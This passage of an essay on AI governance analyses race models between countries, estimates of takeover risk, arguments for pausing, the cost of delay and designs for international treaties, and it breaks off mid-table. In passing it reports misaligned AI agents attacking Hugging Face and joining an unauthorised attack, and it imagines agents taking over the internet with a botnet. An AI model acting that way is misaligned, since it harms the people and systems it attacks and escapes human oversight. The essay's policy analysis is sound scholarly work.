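A more detailed model comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. It allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival, and makes the chance of catastrophe depend on who wins. Several people behind the paper, including Aguirre and Dung, had already argued against racing, but readers can check the mathematics for themselves. The model has two countries and five quantities:

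- Δ (delta) is the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A country receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does.
- *C* is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured on the same scale. It can be far greater than 1.
- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. When it is small, the country that is ahead almost always wins.
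- *s* is the safety of a country's policy. A country that pauses has an *s* of 1, and one that races has an *s* of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, though it is higher than the median answers in the survey that Grace led. A country's expected value is:

P(it wins) × [*s*(own) − (1 − *s*(own)) × *C*] + P(rival wins) × [*s*(rival) × (1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*(rival)) × *C*]

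The first half covers the futures in which the country wins, safely or disastrously, and the second half covers those in which its rival wins. A pause in this model is a delay to make the technology safe, so a country that pauses can still win later. Racing is faster, however. If two equally capable countries adopt the same policy, each wins half the time, but if only one races and σ is 0.1, the one that races wins 82% of the time.

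The table shows what one of two equal countries can expect when *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1:

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, the country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 5, it prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. When *C* is 10, it prefers to pause whether its rival pauses or races.

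To find where these changes happen, let *P* be the country's chance of winning when both adopt the same policy, and let *B* = (1 − *s*) ÷ σ be the boost in speed from racing, which is 1.5 here. The country should pause alongside a pausing rival if:

*C* ≥ *W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^−*B*) × (1 − *P*) − 1

It should pause even though its rival is racing if:

*C* ≥ *s* × *W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

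For two equal countries, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but pausing against a racing rival makes sense only if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. If *W* falls to 0.7, so that the loser shares some of the benefits, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If *W* stays at 1 and σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then adds less to a country's chance of winning.

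Roussel and colleagues distinguish four situations:

- In *Preemption*, the only stable outcome is a race. For the two equal countries in the main example, this happens when *C* is below 1.6.
- In *Trust*, a mutual pause and a race are both stable, and the result depends on what each side expects. This covers values of *C* between 1.6 and 8.9.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both countries pause. This happens above 8.9.
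- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races. It requires a gap in capability.

With a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries adopted the same policy. It therefore has little to gain from racing, and it pauses whatever the laggard does once *C* is above about 1.4. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it races unless *C* is above about 3.6. Subversion occurs between those two values of *C*, where the leader pauses and the laggard races.

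As in the Armstrong model, a lead makes caution easier for the leader. When *C* is between 3.6 and 8.9, the lead also removes the problem of trust, because the laggard can count on the leader to pause and so prefers to pause too. But at lower values of *C*, the lead makes the laggard more reckless. When *C* is 2, for example, a mutual pause is stable between equally capable rivals but not with this gap.

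Whether a threshold of 1.6 is as low as it sounds depends on what zero on the scale represents. When *W* is 1, zero is the value of losing safely to the rival, so *C* compares how much worse extinction is than defeat with how much better victory is than defeat. For someone who thinks extinction is no worse than defeat, *C* is 0, and a 15% risk isn't enough to stop them racing. The American government in Katzke and Futerman's example reasons in the same way, because it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control.

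A higher *C* also reduces the trust needed to pause. In the main example, a country should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will too when *C* is 2, but only 20% confident when *C* is 5.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, σ measures how much luck affects which country wins. It is the inverse of decisiveness, *m*, in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formula one of the two countries always wins. The model therefore doesn't show what governments would do if they suspected that superintelligence was impossible.

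### If racing is almost certain to end in disaster

Roussel and colleagues keep the risk from racing at 15%. The argument that governance is irrelevant starts from a far higher figure. Their formulas also work at that higher risk, though the paper doesn't cover it.

If a superintelligence built in a race is always misaligned, *s* is 0 for a country that races, and the first threshold falls to −0.5 and the second to −1. Since a catastrophe can't be better than defeat, *C* is never negative. It is therefore always above both thresholds, and both countries should pause whatever the other does. Neither is tempted to cheat, because it would gain nothing by winning the race. This holds for any gap in capability, and even for a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction.

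The strongest premise of the irrelevance claim is that nobody could control a superintelligence. If both sides believed this, they would lose the usual reason for breaking an agreement not to build one, which would make a halt easier to agree on.

The case for pausing alone is more fragile. In the formulas, a country that gives up more safety also goes faster, so a reckless rival becomes harder to beat as it becomes more dangerous. That makes sense if the danger comes from cutting corners. MIRI thinks it comes mainly from the technology, in which case racing could become more dangerous without becoming any faster. The last column of this table keeps the boost in speed at its original level:

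| Risk from racing | *C* needed for a stable mutual pause | *C* needed to pause alone | *C* needed to pause alone, with speed boost fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 50% | any | 73 | 0.7 |
| 90% | any | 449 | any |
| 99% | any | 100 | any |
| 100% | any | any | any |

Even a government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction would keep to a mutual pause at a 50% risk of misalignment. With the boost in speed fixed, a 39% risk is enough. People who think misalignment is only fairly likely can therefore accept this argument.

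In the third column, pausing alone is a sensible reply to a racing rival only if *C* is very large or disaster is practically certain. In the last column, it makes sense at much lower risks, but the careful country is safe only if its rival also stops. A racing rival still wins 82% of the time, so if racing is always fatal, disaster happens just as often.

### When only one side is afraid

Governments act on what they believe about the risk, and rivals may believe different things. In the earlier example of two equal countries and a 15% risk, suppose one country thinks *C* is 10 and the other thinks it is 1. The first will pause and the second will race, whatever the other does. By pausing, the first country lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but lowers the chance of disaster only from 15% to 12%. So if only one side fears misalignment, the other will probably build the superintelligence,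 even if the fear is justified.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that warnings about misalignment will lead to a halt. Convincing only the American government, or only the Chinese one, could change who wins without making the world much safer. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail for related reasons. Armed forces want some of the dangerous abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger a pause, and without a way to check, each side would assume the other was continuing in secret.

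Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more afraid. They point to the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that November, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. In a more recent poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

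This shows that concern has spread, but not that any government would give up a strategic advantage because of it. A state can sign a declaration and fund a safety institute while racing. Much of the evidence is also American or British, so we can infer little from it about *C* as Beijing sees it. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. That would weaken the case for a halt, but also the motive to race, so the greater danger is a government that expects superintelligence to bring a strategic advantage but doesn't believe in the risk of misalignment.

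A government that fears misalignment can also try to stop its rival by force. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. Each power would know that if it made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack if possible and by striking data centres if necessary. Fear of misalignment would then hold every power back without requiring any of them to trust a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the major powers are already close to this position.

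Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might gain time, but they doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without large, visible data centres. If projects became secure against hackers, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and a false report about a hidden data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Deterrence also works only if the other side understands it. A government that saw no danger in superintelligence might not expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it.

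### What a pause would have to achieve

Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing removes all of the risk, which seems optimistic. If a pause gave up the same amount of speed but left a 5% risk of catastrophe, compared with 15% for racing, the threshold for a mutual pause would rise from about 1.6 to 2.7. If the pause left a 10% risk, the threshold would be about 6. States will make a large sacrifice for safety only if they expect it to work, so progress in alignment research would make an agreement easier to reach.

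If careful development would fail as surely as a race, rivals would have to agree not to build superintelligence at all until the science changed. They might agree, because each would be choosing between the present world and a disaster. But they would also give up the benefits of a safe win, perhaps for decades, and one of them could decide after a change of government or a promising result that the danger had passed.

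The model also has only one round, whereas real countries can watch each other and respond. This helps them cooperate, but their incentives change along the way. Roussel and colleagues expect that pausing would make sense until further safety work brought less benefit than getting ahead of the rival. An agreement might therefore hold for years and then fail near the end, when a failure would do the most harm. The race might also continue after the first success, because a country that lost to a safe superintelligence could still build an unsafe one.

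Pausing is harder with more players. If the United States and China both paused but a third country raced, each would still face a racing rival, so the relevant threshold would be closer to 8.9 than to 1.6. Leaders also have rivals at home. An American president faces an election every four years and may care more about growth before the next one than about a risk that might take ten years to appear.

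However, countries have more options than the two in the model. They could continue under stricter safety rules, or stop only the most dangerous kinds of research. Roussel and colleagues think this middle course might be rational only in very specific circumstances, but they have not yet modelled it.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Much of the American case for racing depends on the belief that China is already racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In the main example, an American government that sets *C* at 5 should race if China is racing and pause if China would pause, so its decision depends entirely on its judgement of China's intentions.

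Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite his earlier finding that neither China's public statements nor its visible investments support the story. Some people who repeat it may be sincere, but Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has better information than the public and a financial interest in avoiding regulation.

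In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that anyone was in a true race yet. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many of the best models were free to download. More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. Even the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips, which are useful for advanced AI, to China under certain conditions.

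Some evidence suggests that China is also racing to superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. If OpenAI's ambitions count as part of an American race, Alibaba's should count as part of a Chinese one, although a company's plan isn't a national policy and Alibaba has commercial reasons to sound ambitious. The Chinese government could also be hiding a project, although Katzke and Futerman think its data centres would be hard to conceal.

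On balance, the public evidence suggests that Chinese companies are competing hard in AI and that at least one wants to build superintelligence, but not that the Chinese state has committed to building it first. This could change quickly, including in response to American policy. With a *C* of 5, the United States needs only 20% confidence in Chinese restraint to make pausing worthwhile. If American officials wrongly put the chance of restraint at 10%, they will race. The Chinese government would then have good reason to race as well, which would make the officials' pessimism correct.

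## What can governance achieve while alignment remains unsolved?

An agreement between the United States and China to hold back, or one government's limits on its own companies, could change the outcome even though nobody would yet know how to align a superintelligence. Such limits could stop anyone from building one, give researchers more time before someone does, or make every developer use a safety method once researchers find one.

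Prevention works even if alignment is impossible, while buying time helps only if research can succeed in the time available. Spreading an alignment method requires that somebody has one, but it matters because a company that solves alignment has solved it only for its own systems. Suppose five companies are each about to build a superintelligence with a 50% risk of misalignment, and a new method cuts this risk to 5%. The chance that at least one system is misaligned is 23% if all five use the method, but 59% if one refuses.

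That example assumes that failures are independent and that a single misaligned system is enough for disaster. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly, so one refusal might matter less. He also hopes companies will copy safety methods once somebody publishes them. But *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the best safety practices are basic ideas that companies have known about from the start, and that companies don't seem to adopt them under competitive pressure, so someone has to enforce them. A cheap method would probably spread by itself, but it is hard to see how one at the hard end of Dafoe's scale, where safety costs more than the rest of development, would spread without a law.

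### How the difficulty of alignment changes the task

Alignment might come by default, if ordinary training produces systems with goals close enough to human values that people can live with those systems and influence them. It might take effort, if methods within researchers' reach would work but developers who skipped them would get misaligned systems. Or it might require proof, if nearly every system would be dangerous unless its safety had been shown mathematically, which nobody can do today. Governance has a different task in each case, and the speed of takeoff determines when institutions can carry it out.

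| Alignment comes | Main job of governance | If takeoff is slow | If takeoff is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| By default | Help people and AI systems cooperate under rules they all understand | Much like ordinary government, until AI systems improve or replace human institutions | Soon irrelevant, because AI systems take over the job |
| With effort | Make sure every early AGI goes through a sound alignment process | Monitoring, standards and safety norms, before and during takeoff | The same work, nearly all of it before AGI |
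| Only with proof | Stop anyone from building a misaligned system | Policing might prevent disaster and still allow some AI work | Intensive monitoring or limits on computing power, all before AGI |

If takeoff is fast, the useful work has to be done earlier, as the speed claim implies. The same is true if alignment is harder, because institutions can correct fewer mistakes afterwards. A government that expects both has to do almost everything before AGI exists. Governance most clearly becomes irrelevant in the top row, where alignment is easy and well-meaning AI systems do the governing, which is close to the opposite of the slogan.

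The table shows that most current governance measures help if takeoff is slow and alignment is fairly easy. If takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, most of the same measures are irrelevant and some are harmful. For example, a licensing scheme might require companies to pass the best available tests. If alignment just takes effort, the scheme forces careless companies to do the work. If safety requires proof, the tests can't find the problem, and the scheme gives official approval to a lethal system. The priority claim is right to the extent that much current governance work is wasted in the hardest cases.

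Some measures help in every row. Governments can track computing power and AI capabilities so they can respond. Better security at AI laboratories could prevent or slow some kinds of takeoff, and careful development and testing are useful however hard alignment is.

Alignment may also be harder if takeoff is fast. A fast takeoff leaves less time to fix problems, and if abilities jump suddenly, methods that worked on weaker systems may fail. AI systems capable of helping with alignment research might appear only after the jump, too late to help. If difficulty and speed do go together, governments should expect either a slow takeoff with manageable alignment or a fast one with very hard alignment, and plan less for the mixed cases. But the link isn't strict, because progress could be quick up to AGI and then stall for years, or a sudden jump could be far enough away for slow institutions to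 prepare.

### Routes to survival that avoid alignment

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from a simple argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The three philosophers then look for ways in which one of these premises could turn out false. They find four main ones:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
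- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy people.
- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have a reason.

Three of the four stories don't depend on giving AI the right goals. Even the alignment story requires less than developers usually want, because an AI that ignored people and studied obscure mathematics would qualify. The definition of survival is also loose. It excludes near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful choice, but it includes a world where AI systems rule but leave people free in their private lives. Aguirre would say humanity had lost the race in that world.

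A technical plateau would not depend on governance, but one looks unlikely soon. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. Progress could still hit a barrier later. Oversight has a different weakness because small risks add up. Cappelen and colleagues consider survival over thousands of years, and a yearly risk of only 0.1% would leave a 37% chance of surviving for one thousand. They also expect developers to respond to safe systems by building stronger ones, until the old safety techniques no longer work.

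Rivals would have to agree to a ban, and Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the most plausible ways to bring that about. To show how little alarm there was, they quote Amodei saying in an April 2024 interview that "we don't have an emergency". By September 2026 he was giving the Hugging Face attack as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. The attack hurt nobody, but it helped change his mind about the pace of development, though he still opposes a ban.

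If accidents lead to bans, making AI safer now can make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI defeats the same measure and destroys humanity. They advise being ready to use an accident, or a near miss, to argue for a ban. They don't conclude that people should allow accidents to happen, since most single accidents would barely change the chance of a ban.

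They estimate the chance of doom by treating the four stories as layers of protection. Each layer gets a chance of working if the previous ones have failed, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. One of their imaginary forecasters gives a technical plateau a 5% chance, a ban 30%, alignment 20% and oversight 10%:

chance of doom = 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 48%

The same formula can show what a ban is worth to someone who thinks alignment is hopeless. The next table changes the forecaster's figures for alignment and for a ban, and keeps the other two:

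| Chance that alignment works | Doom if a ban has a 30% chance | Doom if a ban has a 60% chance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 27% | 21 points |
| 0% | 60% | 34% | 26 points |

Doubling the chance of a ban achieves more when alignment cannot work than when it might, because there are fewer other protections to rely on. The difference would be larger if oversight also became less likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues give reason to expect this, because AI systems in conflict with people would be harder to monitor. All of these probabilities are invented, and the comparison assumes that powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with people, which Grace and others doubt.

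### Restraint as a condition of safety

Most people who want limits on development see them as a way to reach safe AI eventually. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives the fullest version of this view. He works at Anthropic, though he writes only for himself. He thinks safe development depends on three abilities:

- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop each new level of AI capability safely.
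- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
- *Capability restraint* is the ability to slow or steer development when safety requires it.

Carlsmith argues that safety work takes time, and that developers need enough time at every stage to make sure the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity. If they move on too early even once, they fail. He hopes AI systems will do most of the alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow, but those systems would need time too.

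Some opponents of restraint accept that humanity survives certain realistic scenarios only by slowing down. Carlsmith says their position in those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". People can avoid this conclusion by denying that such scenarios are realistic, but that is harder for a government that puts the risk at 10% and still refuses to prepare for a slowdown.

Carlsmith is most confident about what he calls building the brakes, or gaining the ability to stop AI development if the evidence shows that stopping is necessary. He doesn't think developers should always slow down. The ability to stop should appeal even to people who think misalignment is fairly unlikely, because they could be wrong. But an institution strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could abuse that power.

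A single company or country can use a lead to do safety work, or drop out of the race and do safety research for everyone's benefit. Carlsmith emphasizes collective limits more, since a lead may be short and dropping out doesn't stop the other racers. Within one country, he thinks AI companies should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party approves. He thinks this is fairly achievable, but sees much greater obstacles to limits between countries.

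He also warns against imagining one long pause after which the race resumes. In his preferred system, developers would need approval at each new level of capability, under standards that they could realistically meet and that regulators could adjust if unapproved projects were catching up. Rules that only prohibit development are simpler, but they may forbid the research that the pause was meant to allow. Prevention and buying time for research can therefore conflict, because the strictest ban gives researchers the most time but leaves them the fewest advanced systems to study.

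Carlsmith disagrees with campaigners who think people worried about AI should give up alignment research and work only for a ban. He expects international restraint to be easier to sustain for a few years than for a few decades. If he is right, someone will need a working alignment method when the restraint ends.

### What political will might be worth

Greenblatt also estimates the risk of AI takeover under his five plans for different levels of political will. He puts it at 7% under Plan A, which has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety. Plan D is roughly the world of 2025, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place, and *The current bottleneck is political will* reports his estimate for it as about 45%. His estimate is 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

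These are one researcher's tentative judgements, not results from an experiment or model. Greenblatt takes misalignment very seriously, yet he thinks that moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove more than four-fifths of the risk, and a well-informed person can hold both views without contradiction. He also estimates that the risk is 30 percentage points lower when a company has a small, poorly supported safety team than when it has practically nothing. If these estimates are even roughly right, how careful a developer is matters a great deal while alignment is unsolved.

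Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D rather than Plan A. In Plans C and D, the staff and leaders of AI companies play the main part. In Plan C, the leading company spends its lead of a few months on safety, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems that may be only roughly aligned. The size of an improvement has to be weighed against the chance of achieving it. By his numbers, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the overall risk by 0.38 points, while shifting two points from Plan E to Plan D would reduce it by 0.6.

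MIRI suspects that alignment could take generations, so it would dispute the 7%. Ten years of careful work reduces the risk that far only if that is enough time to find a method that works.

### What would people do with extra time?

When campaigners first called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do all of these things, which he says makes them an almost endless "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He now believes that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce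 the risk of a serious failure. His plan for gaining that time begins with placing external evaluators in each company and ends with coordination between countries.

He wants the time now for two reasons. AI is speeding up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

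Amodei is right that researchers learn more from stronger models. METR's investigators learned things from OpenAI's agents that they could not have learned from any 2023 chatbot, such as how quickly hundreds of agents would join an unauthorised attack. But the same reasoning always favours waiting a little longer before slowing down, since researchers will learn even more from next year's models. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says explicitly that the later developers slow down, the more AI speeds up safety work, and the more useful work they get from each month of delay. It adds that the plan assumes a fairly low risk of catastrophe before the stopping point.

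Governments may also be unable to slow AI development later. *The Closing Window* (2026) studies how they could lose this ability, for instance as powerful hardware spreads and algorithms keep improving. Carlsmith's brakes offer a way to reconcile these arguments. Governments could build the means to stop AI development while they still can, and save most of the delay for when advanced models make research most productive.

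The measures companies have offered so far would cause only short delays. Amodei has since proposed that for 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model, a company should not use it to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. If the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if applied throughout takeoff. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would cause a delay of only two or three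 days, though Lifland suspects that his model slightly underestimates this.

These are middle estimates from a wide range, but all fall far short of the year or two that Amodei considers valuable. Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, presented a similar plan in July. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen suggested spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

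### If the methods cannot work

More time doesn't help researchers whose methods can't succeed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier written that Amodei wanted to slow down to about 50 km/h, when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading about the 14-day waiting period, he revised the speed he attributed to Amodei from 50 to 85 km/h.

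Slowing down helps if developers can learn where the danger begins before they reach it, and Amodei thinks current models provide that information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without really arguing for it. As Mowshowitz describes it, the view is that skilled, well-run work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He agrees that careless developers could make things much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But nobody has shown that the same approach would work for a superintelligence.

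Yudkowsky and Soares think that more time could help, but that today's researchers aren't clever enough to use it. According to Carlsmith, they want to halt AI development and enhance human intelligence until there are people more capable than any living genius, who could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biology, because scientists would have to develop the techniques, create the enhanced people and wait for them to do the research. Computer emulations of human brains could work much faster, but he believes they are a long way off. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

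Carlsmith would rather use the time to make AI systems that can do alignment research safely. But MIRI doubts that enough people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and that doubt applies here too, especially if the AI making the proposal might be misaligned.

The choice between these plans affects which limits governments would need. Automated research might fit into a slowdown of several years, but developers would still need access to advanced models and a great deal of computing power. Enhancing human intelligence would need a longer halt, which could be much stricter. A government that combined one plan's rules with the other's timetable would probably not get the benefits of either.

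If alignment research will never succeed, only a permanent limit would be useful. Carlsmith thinks a permanent decision against superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and he doesn't believe people could enforce it.

### The cost of waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a safe superintelligence would cure most diseases, each additional year of a slowdown means more people die before those cures arrive.

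Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Bostrom that considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would make lives much longer and better. He concludes that once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, they should delay further progress for a few years at most. This holds even if the initial risk of death from superintelligence is 99%, because the best length of delay depends on how fast the risk falls.

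A simplified version of the argument shows how fast that has to be. Let *r* be the risk that a superintelligence built today would kill everyone, *r*′ the risk if someone builds it a year later, and *m* a person's chance of dying from another cause during that year. Waiting improves the person's chance of living to see a safe superintelligence if:

(1 − *m*) × (1 − *r*′) > 1 − *r*, which means *r* − *r*′ > (1 − *r*) × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

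Carlsmith sets *m* at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Bostrom uses 2.5%, on the assumption that people have 40 years left on average. The formula also works for civilisation as a whole, if *m* is the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith puts this at 0.1%. The table gives the fall in risk, in percentage points, that would justify waiting another year:

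| Risk if built today | Individual, *m* = 0.75% | Individual, *m* = 2.5% | Civilisation, *m* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 1.28 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 2.31 | 0.09 |
| 2% | 0.74 | 2.51 | 0.10 |

When the risk is high, even slow progress in reducing it justifies waiting, because people give up only a small chance of success. When the risk is 2%, waiting is never justified under Bostrom's death rate, because the risk would have to fall by 2.51 percentage points, which is more than the full 2. Carlsmith concludes that a fall of between 0.1 and 1 point a year is enough, and thinks researchers could easily achieve this for several years, though maybe not for decades. He criticises campaigners who would keep restrictions in place for a risk of 1% or less, or until someone produces a formal proof of safety.

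Greenblatt's figures suggest much faster progress than the table requires. A fall from 45% to 7% over ten years averages 3.8 points a year. A person's chance of living to see a safe superintelligence would be 55% if someone built it now and 86% if they built it after the ten years, or 72% with Bostrom's death rate. This doesn't prove that ten years is better than five, since the first few years of research would probably achieve the most. Some of the improvement would also come from enforcing safety measures rather than from the extra time.

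The calculation leaves out a lot. Older people have more to lose from a delay than younger ones. Future generations would lose very little from it and gain a great deal from a lower risk of extinction, and Carlsmith calls ignoring them "a morally glaring omission". The other dangers may also change during a delay, since weaker AI tools could make the world safer, or could help more people create biological weapons and so make a long delay more dangerous.

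The formula's strangest result is that if alignment research makes no progress at all, a superintelligence should be built at once, even at a 99% risk of death. This is because the formula includes only the chance of reaching a safe superintelligence and gives no value to ordinary life in the meantime. A person with 40 years left who expected a safe superintelligence to provide a thousand would be trading those 40 years for a 1% chance of a thousand, or about ten years on average.

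## Can limits on AI development hold while companies and states compete?

The case for waiting assumes that someone can make every company and country wait. If a limit on AI development fails as soon as one of them ignores it, governance is irrelevant in practice, however much good a lasting limit would do.

### Why a limit might not hold

A limit has to cover nearly everyone who could build a superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

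An agreement to limit AI development becomes more fragile as the technology spreads, because even small chances of cheating add up. Suppose five developers are capable of building a superintelligence, and each has a 2% chance per year of secretly breaking the agreement. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep it for ten years is 36%. With twenty developers, it is less than 2%. These figures are invented, but they show why an agreement needs inspectors who can catch cheating early.

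Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to inspect. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a small number of suppliers. Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor or prevent, because a few people can do it almost anywhere. Better algorithms also make any hardware that escapes a limit more powerful, as long as its owner can get them.

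Progress in algorithms could have a large effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. Suppose somebody hides 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and each performs 10^15 useful operations a second. Training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system from 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, would take them eight years. After five more years of progress in algorithms, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 12 days.

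Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite a finding that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could make a treaty's limits obsolete with almost no warning.

Halting development is also simpler than approving more of it. To check a halt, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. To approve the next step, an international body would have to judge whether a new system was safe, and Carlsmith thinks it would struggle to do so unless members shared algorithms and other secrets. Some countries would refuse, and those that agreed would be giving their best methods to any member planning to leave. Carlsmith adds that security may be so poor that the secrets leak anyway, in which case sharing them would do little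 extra harm.

He is most worried that international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development. Restraint could also strengthen authoritarian states relative to their rivals, or cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. If progress builds up behind a limit and is released all at once when the limit ends, society will have no time to adapt.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, but think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. That should worry anyone who expects alignment to succeed, but it adds little to the case for a halt for readers who, like MIRI, expect that nobody would control the system, because they already have a stronger reason to want one.

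### Three designs for an international limit

The draft treaty is the strictest of three prominent proposals. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group says it calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. In a note for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill outlined a third option, a global convention that would meet just as AI progress was about to speed up dramatically.

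| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, unmonitored groups of chips, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Inspectors and a technical body under a US–China council, plus each country's own intelligence services | Export controls and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
| Plan A | Runaway self-improvement by AI systems, with a pause in the mid-2030s | The United States and China, by tracking chips and auditing data centres | Tracking is supposed to make cheating impossible |
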